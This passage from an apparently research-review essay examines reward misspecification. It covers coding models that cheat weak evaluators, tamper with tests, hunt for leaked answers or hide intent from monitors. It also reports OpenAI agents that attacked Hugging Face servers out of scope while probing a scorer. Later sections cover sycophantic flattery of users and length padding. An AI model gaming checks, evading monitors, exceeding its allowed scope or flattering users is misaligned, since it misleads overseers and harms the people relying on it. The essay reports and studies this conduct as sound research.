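When the prompt described the cheating methods, pass rates on the weak evaluator rose in all four models, while pass rates on the strict one stayed near zero. Prompts that prohibited cheating delayed and reduced it but didn't prevent it. In a second version, the models learned about the methods from documents in an earlier stage of training, and the prompt never mentioned cheating. Confirmed hacks accounted for most of the gap between the two pass rates in that version.

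The weak evaluator gave hacks full marks, so the reward favoured them over failed honest attempts. Prior knowledge also mattered, because a model can't be rewarded for a method it never tries. Hu and colleagues didn't train a matching set of models with the strict evaluator as the reward, so they can't say how much a better reward would have helped.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, asked whether training in good character protects a model from a bad reward. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in exploitable coding environments raised its cheating rate on the short ImpossibleBench problems from 3% to 38%. They also trained versions of the model to follow a set of written rules, including never to game an evaluation, but these versions still learned to cheat on the coding tasks. Rewarding them for following the rules on other prompts during the same training didn't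 reduce the cheating, which the coding environments still rewarded.

Flawed tests don't always make a model worse, though. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) ran a repair experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python tasks. One group of training runs used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used a separate suite with about 105 per task. Both groups used the same model, tasks, amount of training and random seeds. Zhang chose the main comparison in advance.

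The original tests often rewarded programs that failed the larger suite. Zhang examined all 2,821 such cases and found that the program was wrong in about 48% of them. In many of the rest, the larger suite was at fault or the task was ambiguous. Yet after 400 training steps, the models trained on the larger suite did only 0.2 percentage points better on new tasks. The share of wrongly rewarded programs began training at its long-run level and didn't grow.

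So the proxy was wrong, but training didn't make the model exploit it more. One likely reason is that each weak test suite accepted a different wrong program, so the model had no general trick to learn. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a single command that ended the test run early worked on every task. Zhang's models were also small and trained briefly, so larger models might find ways to exploit the same tests.

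The Qwen Team reports a much larger improvement from better rewards. They filtered out tasks with unreliable tests and monitored the steps the model took, not just its final code. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the rate of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the rate solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The team changed the training tasks as well as the reward, so the improvement can't be credited to the reward alone, and the figures depend on how accurately the team detected cheating. Still, such a change would be unlikely if the reward could not express honest problem-solving.

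We can't tell from a simple correlation whether a reward favours cheating. In the same team's records from environments that already had some defences, runs where the model tailored its code to visible tests succeeded 51.6% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all runs. Runs where it retrieved parts of an existing solution succeeded 72.3% of the time. Models may tailor their code mainly when a task is hard, which would lower their success rate even if the shortcut helped. An investigator has to compare cheating and honest attempts at the same task.

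Models may also keep trying to cheat after they leave the environment that rewarded cheating. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) ran nine models on 20 difficult tasks from three large software projects, three times each. Gui blocked internet access and removed later versions of the code from each project's history, so there was no leaked answer to find. All the models except Claude Opus 4.8 still repeatedly searched for one. Some looked for later changes in the history, then in the underlying storage, and finally across the whole computer.

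The searches were more common on harder tasks, and Gui observed none on two simple tasks, one of which was correcting an email address. Gui flagged only one search by Claude Opus 4.8, a search of installed software during a task about a build failure, and considered it ordinary engineering. Some of the other searches may have been innocent too, since a programmer might list installed files for many reasons. Gui didn't test any GPT models.

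The searches couldn't recover the answer, so success in this environment can't explain why the models searched. Gui argues that the models learned the shortcut in earlier training environments that leaked answers. This is plausible, but pretraining text, for example, may also have taught them where to look. Testing Gui's explanation would require comparing copies of a model trained with and without leaked answers.

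The cause of the Hugging Face incident is even less certain. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Khursheed and colleagues note that the agents attacked even though they had identified the target as out of scope in their reasoning. METR investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. This behaviour resembles the searches for hidden tests, and Khursheed and colleagues suggest that training which rewarded rule-breaking "could be one factor". To attribute the attack to such a reward, an investigator would need to know what earlier training had rewarded and whether the same model behaved differently before that training.

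### Solving the task in the intended spirit

Someone could accept all of this and still argue that designers want more than correct outputs and untouched tests. They want models to solve problems in the intended spirit, which perhaps no reward can capture. The Qwen Team comes close to this view when it calls intent "underspecified by nature" and argues that people often can't state all their expectations until a counterexample shows them what they left out.

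But that describes a difficulty in writing the objective down. If a designer can look at a surprising solution and say whether it is acceptable, that verdict could serve as the solution's reward, as long as the designer's verdicts don't conflict. If the verdicts depend on the designer's mood or the order of the examples, the first of the five questions has no stable answer yet, and we can't ask whether a reward encodes the objective.

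*TritonRL* (2025) describes a case where the intent of a task was easy to specify. Researchers asked models to write kernels, which are small, fast programs for graphics processors. Some models called an existing library instead, and their outputs passed the tests. A reward can require both correct outputs and code that computes them without the library.

Copied solutions are a better candidate for an expressivity gap. Suppose one agent works out a fix, and another finds the same fix in the project's history and copies it exactly. The final code is identical, so a reward computed only from that code must score both agents equally. That form of reward has a gap, much like the one for the robotic hand judged from a single camera image. The gap disappears if the trainer also records the commands each agent ran.

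A model might also reproduce a fix it remembers from its training data. Its commands and final code could match those of a model that worked the fix out, so even a complete transcript might not show the difference. Gui avoids this problem by counting recall as honest work. Designers who want to forbid recall would need a reward based on other evidence, such as whether the fix appeared in the training data. Even that wouldn't prove the model had remembered it, so their objective may be unmeasurable at present.

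Recording every command makes cheating observable, but a person or program still has to recognise it. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested language models on 517 records of coding sessions that covered 54 kinds of hack. The best model scored 63% when it saw sessions together, on a measure that penalises both missed hacks and false alarms, and scored lower when it saw each session alone. Models had particular trouble with hacks that depended on the meaning of the code rather than its surface form.

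Using a monitor as part of the reward can introduce another misspecification. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Bowen Baker and co-authors at OpenAI, March 2025) found that a monitor caught far more cheating in coding tasks when it could read a model's reasoning as well as its actions. But when the researchers trained a model against such a monitor, the model learned to hide its intentions. The designers wanted the model to stop cheating, but the proxy penalised only the cheating that the monitor could detect.

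People also have to agree on what counts as cheating, and the definition they choose can greatly affect a measurement. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

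Counting these attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measure of the model's abilities. The figures differ because of how the evaluator chooses to score the same attempts. A trainer has to make the same choice when designing a reward, because rewarding stolen answers will teach the model to steal them.

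The Qwen Team goes further and concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective" as models become more capable. This is a reasonable prediction about test suites and monitors, since a stronger model can find flaws that a weaker one missed, but it doesn't follow for every possible reward. A reward that gives 1 only to correct programs with untouched tests and no forbidden copying would favour the right behaviour however capable the model became, but trainers can only approximate it.

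The documented coding failures are therefore mostly proxy measurement errors. A trainer could have caught the lookup tables by testing on new inputs, the edited tests by restoring the originals, and the false success signals by isolating the evaluator. Catching copied solutions also requires a record of what the model did. Undecidability and the difficulty of detecting subtle cheating limit these corrections, but neither shows that the designers wanted something no reward could encode.

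## Models that flatter users

Honest advice is harder to test than code. It can even be hard to say what counts as sycophancy, because a model that agrees with a user who is right has done nothing wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore count only inappropriate agreement, in which a model endorses something it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. It takes four main forms:

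- Agreeing with a false claim: a user suggests a wrong answer and the model adopts it.
- Abandoning a correct answer: the model answers correctly, the user objects, and the model gives in.
- Praising poor work: the model is kinder about a poem or an argument because the user wrote it.
- Endorsing bad conduct: the model tells a user who has treated someone badly that they did nothing wrong.

All four concern what the model tells the user, not how warmly it says it. People seem to distinguish the two. In an experiment in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated sycophantic chatbots far higher than other chatbots on uncritical agreement, but only moderately higher on excitement.

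### Questions with a right answer

For the first two forms, designers can state their objective without mentioning a reward. They want the model's final answer to be correct, whatever the user believes and however often the user objects. A reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one encodes this objective. The state includes the whole conversation, so there is no expressivity gap.

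The reward has to score whether the final answer is correct, not whether the model kept its first answer. If a trainer penalised every change of answer, the model would learn to defend its mistakes. With a reward for correctness, a model that starts out wrong earns the reward by accepting a valid correction.

Developers can compute a reward for true answers whenever they know the correct answer, as they do for many questions in mathematics and medicine. But many have trained chat models on people's comparisons of responses, which measure truth much less directly.

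In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) argued early on that these comparisons encourage flattery. They first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

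They then looked for the cause in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public data on helpfulness. GPT-4 labelled each pair of responses on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs, and they fitted a statistical model to predict from these labels which response people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful responses.

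Sharma and colleagues also wrote responses to 266 common misconceptions and scored them with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. The reward model scored a persuasive, flattering response above a brief correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the flattering response still scored higher 45% of the time. People also preferred the explained corrections to these flattering responses overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

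The 95% figure overstates the preference for agreement. The researchers used another reward model to pick each flattering response from 4,096 attempts, while people wrote the corrections without supporting detail. Much of the preference may be for detail and polish. The human raters couldn't check the facts because they had no internet access, so their errors on hard questions look like ordinary labelling mistakes.

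Later work found a weaker and less consistent preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared how often people preferred the more agreeable response in a pair with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The more agreeable response led by 10.6 percentage points in the data that Sharma and colleagues had used and by 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on responses to their own prompts. It led by 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Some of this preference is harmless, because many of the users' claims were true.

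The preference was much stronger in some cases where agreement does harm. When Chatbot Arena users made invalid claims about morality or their relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in favour of the more agreeable response. For the same kind of claim in Community Alignment, the difference was 2.3 points in favour of the less agreeable response. So people don't always reward flattery, and how developers collect comparisons may matter a great deal.

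### How training amplifies a small preference

A reward that slightly favours agreement can change a model's behaviour considerably. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty to work out when this happens.

Suppose a user states something false. The reference model agrees with the user 30% of the time and corrects them 70%, and agreeing earns 0.1 more reward than correcting. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.1/0.1), or about 2.7, so the optimal policy agrees 54% of the time. If correcting earned 0.1 more reward instead, the rate of agreement would fall to 14%.

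Rewards usually vary among agreeing responses and among correcting ones, so Shapira and colleagues compare the average of exp(r/β) for the two groups, using responses from the reference model. Flattery increases exactly when the average is higher for agreeing responses. Because the exponential gives the most weight to the highest rewards, a few very persuasive flattering responses can outweigh many poor ones.

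For example, suppose every correction earns a reward of 0.2, while 99% of agreeing responses earn 0 and the other 1% earn 1. The average reward for agreement is 0.01. With β = 1, the optimal policy agrees 26% of the time, slightly less than the reference model. With β = 0.1, it agrees 93% of the time, because it concentrates on the rare responses that earn 1. A developer who checked only average rewards, or tested only weak optimisation, would miss the problem.

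Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour flattery. For each of a set of questions on which the user was wrong, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers used the reward models for best-of-n sampling, flattery increased with n on the questions where the reward had favoured agreement and decreased on the others. This is good evidence that the reward caused the change, because the model and the method of optimisation were the same for both groups of questions.

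Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a user's false claim. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing flattery is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the two exponential averages. In the first example, this penalty is 0.1, which cancels the extra reward for agreeing. In the example with rare persuasive responses, it is about 0.34.

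The corrected reward is still one number for each response, so it has the same form as the original. This penalty only returns the model to the reference model's rate of agreement, which was 30% in the example. In the first example, a penalty of 0.36 would reduce the rate to about 3%. Trainers would also need a program that reliably detects agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit its mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty in training, but they report that Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy in 2024 by subtracting a similar signal during best-of-n sampling.

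Sharma and colleagues had already tried two other fixes. They told a model to write flattering responses to the misconceptions, then used different rewards to select the best of 4,096. On the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model selected a sycophantic response about 75% of the time. An ideal reward that always scored truthful responses higher reduced this to about 25%. Adding a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation that the reward model read also helped, but much less.

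All these rewards scored the same kind of responses one at a time, so about 50 of the 75 percentage points came from what the reward measured. The other 25 probably came from questions on which the model, which was instructed to flatter, never wrote a truthful response that could be selected. The split would differ for a model without those instructions, but the experiment shows that a better reward of the same form can remove most of this kind of flattery.

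### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

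OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its second explanation, it said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A simple calculation shows how an added reward can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores an honest review of a business plan 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the total reward is a weighted average, the flattering review gets the higher total once the ratings have more than a third of the weight. OpenAI's accounts don't include the real weights.

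OpenAI's checks before release also missed the problem. The model did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users. The trial couldn't be an independent check on the new reward, because both relied on whether users liked the responses.

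The episode fits the measurement explanation well. The previous version had also learned from a combined reward, and it was noticeably less sycophantic. But restoring it also reversed changes to the model's memory and training data, so the restoration did not test the reward change alone. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish separate tests of each change.

### When users prefer the flattering answer

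Calling the GPT-4o failure a measurement error may seem odd, since a thumbs-up accurately records that a user liked a response. Shapira and colleagues make a similar point about comparisons, arguing that if a test suite or proof checker favours bad responses, the developers specified it badly, whereas a reward model that favours flattery may accurately reflect what people prefer.

Several experiments suggest that people prefer flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 2,405 participants in total. In two, people imagined themselves in a dispute where online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a response that either supported them or sided with the readers. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

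People who received sycophantic responses trusted the source more and were more willing to use it again. They also rated the responses as better, by about 9% in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same paper. Yet people who discussed a real conflict with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who used the non-sycophantic one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes.

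These results cover only people's intentions immediately after one conversation. Cheng and colleagues couldn't know who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. Still, a reward based on users' ratings would have favoured the chatbot that made people less willing to repair their relationships.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found a related effect on opinions. Compared with a control group, people became more moderate in their initial leanings after talking to an ordinary chatbot. A more sycophantic chatbot produced no clear change, so flattery removed a benefit of the conversation.

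Whether developers have made an error here depends on what they wanted. If they wanted users to enjoy the conversation and come back, then the ratings measured their objective well, and critics should challenge the objective itself. OpenAI wanted something else, since its published guidelines for model behaviour explicitly discourage sycophancy. A reward based on those guidelines would have scored the flattering responses lower. The developers used the wrong criterion, so the failure is a proxy measurement error.

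Choosing the wrong thing to measure differs in practice from mislabelling, because more ratings or a better reward model will make the proxy predict the wrong thing more accurately. Developers can distinguish the two errors by giving raters the correct answer before they compare responses. If raters then choose the response that corrects the user, they had lacked information. Raters who still choose the flattering response prefer it for some other reason, and developers need to ask a different question or use a different measure.

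Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may prefer flattering responses because they share the user's mistaken belief, or simply because they like a supportive response. They conjecture that a reward will favour flattery more if the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses. The strong preference for agreement in Chatbot Arena fits this conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for a comparison to test it.

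Automated judges can also have the wrong criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model with rubrics that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness, and compared it with versions trained on rubrics that played down the same values. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the rubrics that emphasised these values. Only the criteria differed, so they caused the increase. But the researchers had searched for values that would make a judge favour flattery, and when they chose values at random, emphasising them could either increase or reduce inappropriate agreement.

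In cases of bad conduct, developers could replace users' ratings with the judgement of people outside the dispute. This would come closer to measuring fairness, though Cheng and colleagues warn that their comparison responses, which came from Reddit users and advice columnists, probably reflect American norms. Outside judgement would also leave out what helps a particular person. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes some ChatGPT users who feared that constant validation would reinforce bad decisions, and others who valued the model as an accessible source of therapeutic support.

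After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help when flattery leads to an obvious disappointment, such as a failed business, but it may not help someone who never apologises to a friend and remains convinced that they were right. Designers want the user's life to go better, and that objective is partly unmeasurable if the benefit appears only years later or depends on what would have happened otherwise. However, the immediate effects that Cheng and colleagues found are measurable, and a developer could have tested for them before releasing a model.

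### When only consistency matters

The expressivity explanation is strongest for questions without a right answer. On these questions, designers may want only for the model to give every user the same verdict, and scores for individual responses can't encode that requirement.

Feedback on creative work comes close to this case. Sharma and colleagues asked assistants to comment on the same poems, arguments and mathematical solutions with different introductions. The comments were more positive when users said they liked the text or had written it, and more negative when they said they disliked it. The researchers could detect this bias only by comparing reviews of the same text, because a generous review of a poem may be reasonable on its own.

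Suppose the designers accept any mark from 5 to 7 out of 10 for a certain poem, because fair critics differ in how strict they are. A model that gives the poem 7 when the user wrote it and 5 when a stranger did stays within the acceptable range both times. A reward that scores each review separately can't penalise this difference without also penalising a consistently strict or generous critic. But if the model gives the user's poem 9, the same reward can penalise that review for being wrong. The expressivity gap therefore covers only differences within the acceptable range, which here are at most two marks.

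Designers can also close the gap by narrowing that range. They could ask critics to mark each poem without knowing who wrote it, then reward the model for giving a mark close to their average, say 6. This rules out some reasonable reviews, but few designers would mind. Any who did could score pairs of reviews together, as with the two users who asked about the same argument.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which users describe themselves and their beliefs, then ask the model to choose between two political or philosophical positions. Three small open models sided with the user in 92% to 94% of the responses that took a clear position. A model that ignored the user's views would do so about half the time. Many designers would prefer the model to explain both positions without choosing one. A reward for individual responses can encode that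 preference, because the same balanced answer is then best for every user.

### Flattery before preference training

All these explanations assume that the reward contributes to the flattery, which may not be true. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. During that training, its feedback became more biased and it repeated users' mistakes more often, but not every form of sycophancy increased.

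Yang and colleagues traced sycophancy through the training of three open models with between three and eight billion parameters. They tested each model after pretraining, after fine-tuning on example conversations, after training on preferences, and in its final version. They used the opinion test and two others. One measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The other measured social sycophancy, which includes validating users, avoiding direct guidance and accepting a doubtful premise. Averaging their results over the three models gives these rates:

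| Test | After pretraining | After example conversations | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Siding with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Social sycophancy | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Over all nine, the average change was close to zero. The largest single increase after fine-tuning was 11.7 points, in one model's rate of siding with users' opinions. It occurred after preference training, during a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

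Preference training therefore did not create most of the flattery in these models, but the reward may still be partly responsible. A reward that strongly favoured honest answers should have reduced the high initial rates, yet on two of the three tests the average rate did not fall.

Yang and colleagues also point out that much of the example data came from other language models that had gone through preference training. A model can therefore copy flattery that an earlier model learned from a faulty reward. The three models are also small, so the same stages might contribute differently in larger ones.

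Cheng and colleagues found that larger commercial models were sycophantic too. The 11 models they tested, from the GPT-4o generation, endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When online readers had unanimously or largely blamed the person asking, the models still sided with that person in 51% of cases. These rates may not apply to the several newer generations that developers have since released.

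Some flattery also depends on the information a model has about its user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before each question and found that inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points across 14 models. They didn't retrain the models, so no change in the reward can explain the increase. The cause may be that earlier training included too few conversations in which the model had detailed information about a user and still had to disagree.

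The evidence therefore supports different causes for different parts of the problem. On questions with a right answer, changing what the reward measured removed most of the flattery in one experiment with hard misconceptions. In personal advice, users' preferences can cause flattery to be rewarded even when every rating is accurate. Much of the tendency to flatter in the three open models came from earlier training, and the later rewards did not correct it.

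An expressivity gap could explain at most the differences between answers to different users that remain when each answer is acceptable on its own. None of these experiments measured the size of those differences. Researchers could find out by training one copy of a model on separate scores and another on paired scores, with the same judge providing both.

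## Models that write too much

Padding is the easiest of the four failures to trace to a cause because researchers can measure length by counting words, whereas identifying flattery takes judgement. They can compare the rewards of equally long answers, or train a model to maximise length alone and see how much of the usual training result this reproduces.

Designers want an answer to be as long as the question needs. Ten sentences are too many if three of them contain everything useful, and one sentence is too few if it leaves out a warning the reader needs. A reward that scores each response separately can express this preference. Suppose a question calls for three facts, and the reward gives 1 point for each fact and subtracts 0.1 for each sentence that adds nothing. A three-sentence answer with all three facts earns 3, the same answer padded to ten sentences earns 2.3, and a single sentence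 with one fact earns 1.

Each response's score is independent of what the model tells other users, so the conflict over giving two users the same verdict doesn't arise. Padding can therefore occur without an expressivity gap. Someone has to judge which sentences add nothing, but a careful reader can usually do that during training.

### Readers who want different lengths

However, readers differ in how much detail they want in answer to the same question. A pharmacist and a patient might both ask what a drug does, and the pharmacist might want a sentence while the patient wants a page. If they type the same words, no reward can favour a short answer for one and a long answer for the other. But the policy can't treat them differently either, because it receives the same prompt both times. A different form of reward wouldn't supply the missing information about the reader.

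*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that the expected length is ill-defined for many queries and that stating a length in the prompt removes the ambiguity. If one prompt asks for at most 50 words and another asks for a full page, a reward can score each answer against the length its prompt requested.

When a prompt requests a particular length, the reward has to check whether the answer complies. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models on prompts that set a word limit. One reward gave 1 to answers within the limit, and the other gave 1 to answers that exceeded it. In testing, models trained on the first reward never exceeded the limit, and models trained on the second always did. The two rewards have the same form and are equally easy to compute. The experiment shows that a model can learn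 to ignore an explicit request for brevity if the reward favours length. It doesn't explain how padding arises in ordinary training, because the second reward was deliberately perverse.

A stated length is less useful when readers can't tell in advance how much explanation they need. The model could give them a short answer and offer more, and a trainer could score the whole conversation. A reader may also set a limit too short to fit a necessary safety warning. Designers then have to choose between keeping to the limit and including the warning, but a reward can encode either choice.

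### How much of the reward came from length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of RLHF's improvement at the time came from longer responses. They trained seven-billion-parameter models on three sets of comparisons. In WebGPT, people had judged pairs of long answers to questions. In Stack, answers to technical questions were ranked by upvotes. In RLCD, a language model had written one response to be helpful and the other to be unhelpful.

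Responses grew longer in all three cases. To measure how much of the rise in reward came from length, the researchers grouped responses whose lengths differed by at most 20 tokens and compared rewards before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among responses of similar length.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length. It gave the highest reward to responses of a chosen target length and less to shorter or longer ones. With WebGPT's target of 156 tokens, for example, a 78-token response earned half the maximum. Language models standing in for human annotators then compared the trained models' responses with those of the original model.

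| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2% figure is uncertain because few of the trained WebGPT responses were as short as the original ones. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the two sets of responses closer in length, the share was 15%. Stack's high share may be partly due to a length limit that its responses had nearly reached before training.

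The win rates don't show that the added text was worthless, either. The simulated annotators may favour long answers, but when Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of eight responses from the original WebGPT model, those responses won only 48% of the time. They were longer than the responses from the model trained on length, so training on length must have changed more than the word count. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition and so pushed the model towards more descriptive answers.

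In WebGPT, people preferred the longer response in only 55.7% of comparisons, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among responses to the same prompt. The reward model generalised poorly, learning a strong preference for length from labels that favoured it only slightly.

An experiment on Stack supports this diagnosis. The researchers removed comparisons until the shorter response was preferred as often as the longer one, then trained a new reward model and a new policy. The new policy's responses averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before any training, and the simulated annotators preferred them to the standard policy's responses 57% of the time. Annotators who favoured length would have rated the shorter responses lower, so the result is probably not an artefact of the evaluation.

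The same repair failed on other datasets. It reduced the reward model's accuracy on WebGPT from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, and hardly changed the correlation with length on RLCD.

### Separating length from quality in the reward model

Removing comparisons throws away information about quality as well as length. *ODIN* (2024) describes a method that keeps all the comparisons:

1. The reward model gives each response two numbers, one for quality and one for length.
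2. Training raises the sum of the two numbers for the response people preferred, as ordinary training does with a single number.
3. Extra training terms make the length number follow the token count and remove any correlation between the quality number and the token count. Another term discourages the two numbers from relying on the same internal features.
4. Developers discard the length number and use the quality number as the reward.

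The length number captures the part of people's preferences that length can predict, so the quality number accounts for the rest. This nearly eliminated the quality number's correlation with length, and accuracy on new comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. In a small study with eight students, the raters preferred responses from policies trained this way to equally long responses from policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

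The correction was far from complete, though. When people had preferred the shorter response, the ordinary reward model scored it higher 39.3% of the time and the new one 45.4%, so the new model still scored the longer response higher in most of these cases. A reward can have no overall correlation with length and still make many length-related mistakes in individual comparisons.

Wang and colleagues describe a reward as compressing human values into a single score, and write that length survives the compression because it is easier to represent than a subtle quality such as conciseness. But *ODIN*'s quality score is also a single number, and such a score can reflect conciseness as well as length because the network reads the whole response before producing the score. Length may be easier to learn, which would explain why a reward model makes this particular error, but it doesn't mean a correct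 reward model is impossible.

Labellers may themselves also favour longer responses, and more labels of the same kind won't correct that. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead group responses by length and penalise the reward model if its scores are distributed differently between groups. This assumes that longer responses are no better on average, which may be false for questions that need detail.

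### Adjusting a judge's verdicts for length

Developers also need to notice padding when they evaluate a finished model, but a judge that favours length can hide it. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested the baseline against itself, which gives a win rate of 50%. Its win rate rose to 64.3% when they told it to answer in as much detail as possible and fell to 22.9% when they told it to be concise.

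They corrected for this with a regression. They first collected the judge's verdicts on each model, then fitted a formula that predicts them:

probability of winning = σ(model + φ × length difference + instruction).

The first term measures how good the model is, and the last measures how hard the instruction is for it compared with the baseline. The length difference is in standard deviations, and the formula flattens it so that very large differences add little. The weight φ measures how much the judge favours length. After fitting the formula, the researchers set the length difference to zero and recalculated the win rate. The new rate estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

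Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline, but its answers are one standard deviation longer and φ is 0.8. The flattened length difference is 0.76, so the length term is about 0.61 and the model wins 65% of the time. Without the length term, it wins 50%.

After the correction, the baseline's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the concise and detailed prompts. The rank correlation between the benchmark and Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The comparison covered only 38 models, so chance could account for the increase (p = 0.07). Chatbot Arena's voters may also favour long answers, so a higher correlation with their votes doesn't necessarily mean that the benchmark measures quality better.

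Developers can exploit the corrected score too. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that compared well with the baseline's. The formula then treated the losses as an effect of length, and the corrected win rate rose to 25.9%, compared with 3.7% uncorrected. Restricting the size of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* found a simpler weakness. Changing only a model's target length moved its corrected win rate between 23% and 29%.

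### Corrections that go too far

A reward that ignores length can be as wrong as one that favours it, because some questions need long answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and co-authors on prompts where people prefer the longer response. On these prompts, balancing the data more than doubled the reward model's failure rate, and so did using two numbers, as *ODIN* does.

Some corrections reverse the bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models trained on data chosen to remove the preference for verbosity could prefer concise wrong answers to correct ones. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) tested a crude correction based only on length, in a single run. The reward model's accuracy rose from 42% to 72% on a benchmark's hard comparisons but fell from 87.6% to 46.3% on the easy ones. One would expect this if the better answer is usually longer in the easy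 comparisons and shorter in the hard ones.

Removing one bias can also leave others for the policy to exploit. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes how reward models can favour many paragraphs, bold text or exclamation marks, and Dubois and colleagues mention a bias towards lists. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting for length is most likely to redirect training towards flattery and a confident tone, because these tend to occur in longer responses.

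The direction of such a shift probably depends on the reward model. *reward-lens* (2026) tested two and found that one rewarded confident wording and heavy formatting while the other penalised both. It used only two pairs of responses for each feature, so even the direction is uncertain.

### When the optimiser favours long wrong answers

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can grow wordier even if the reward doesn't depend on length. Many developers train them with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each question, and training favours those with above-average rewards. How strongly training favours or discourages an answer depends on its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. But GRPO also divides each answer's contribution to the training update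 by the answer's length.

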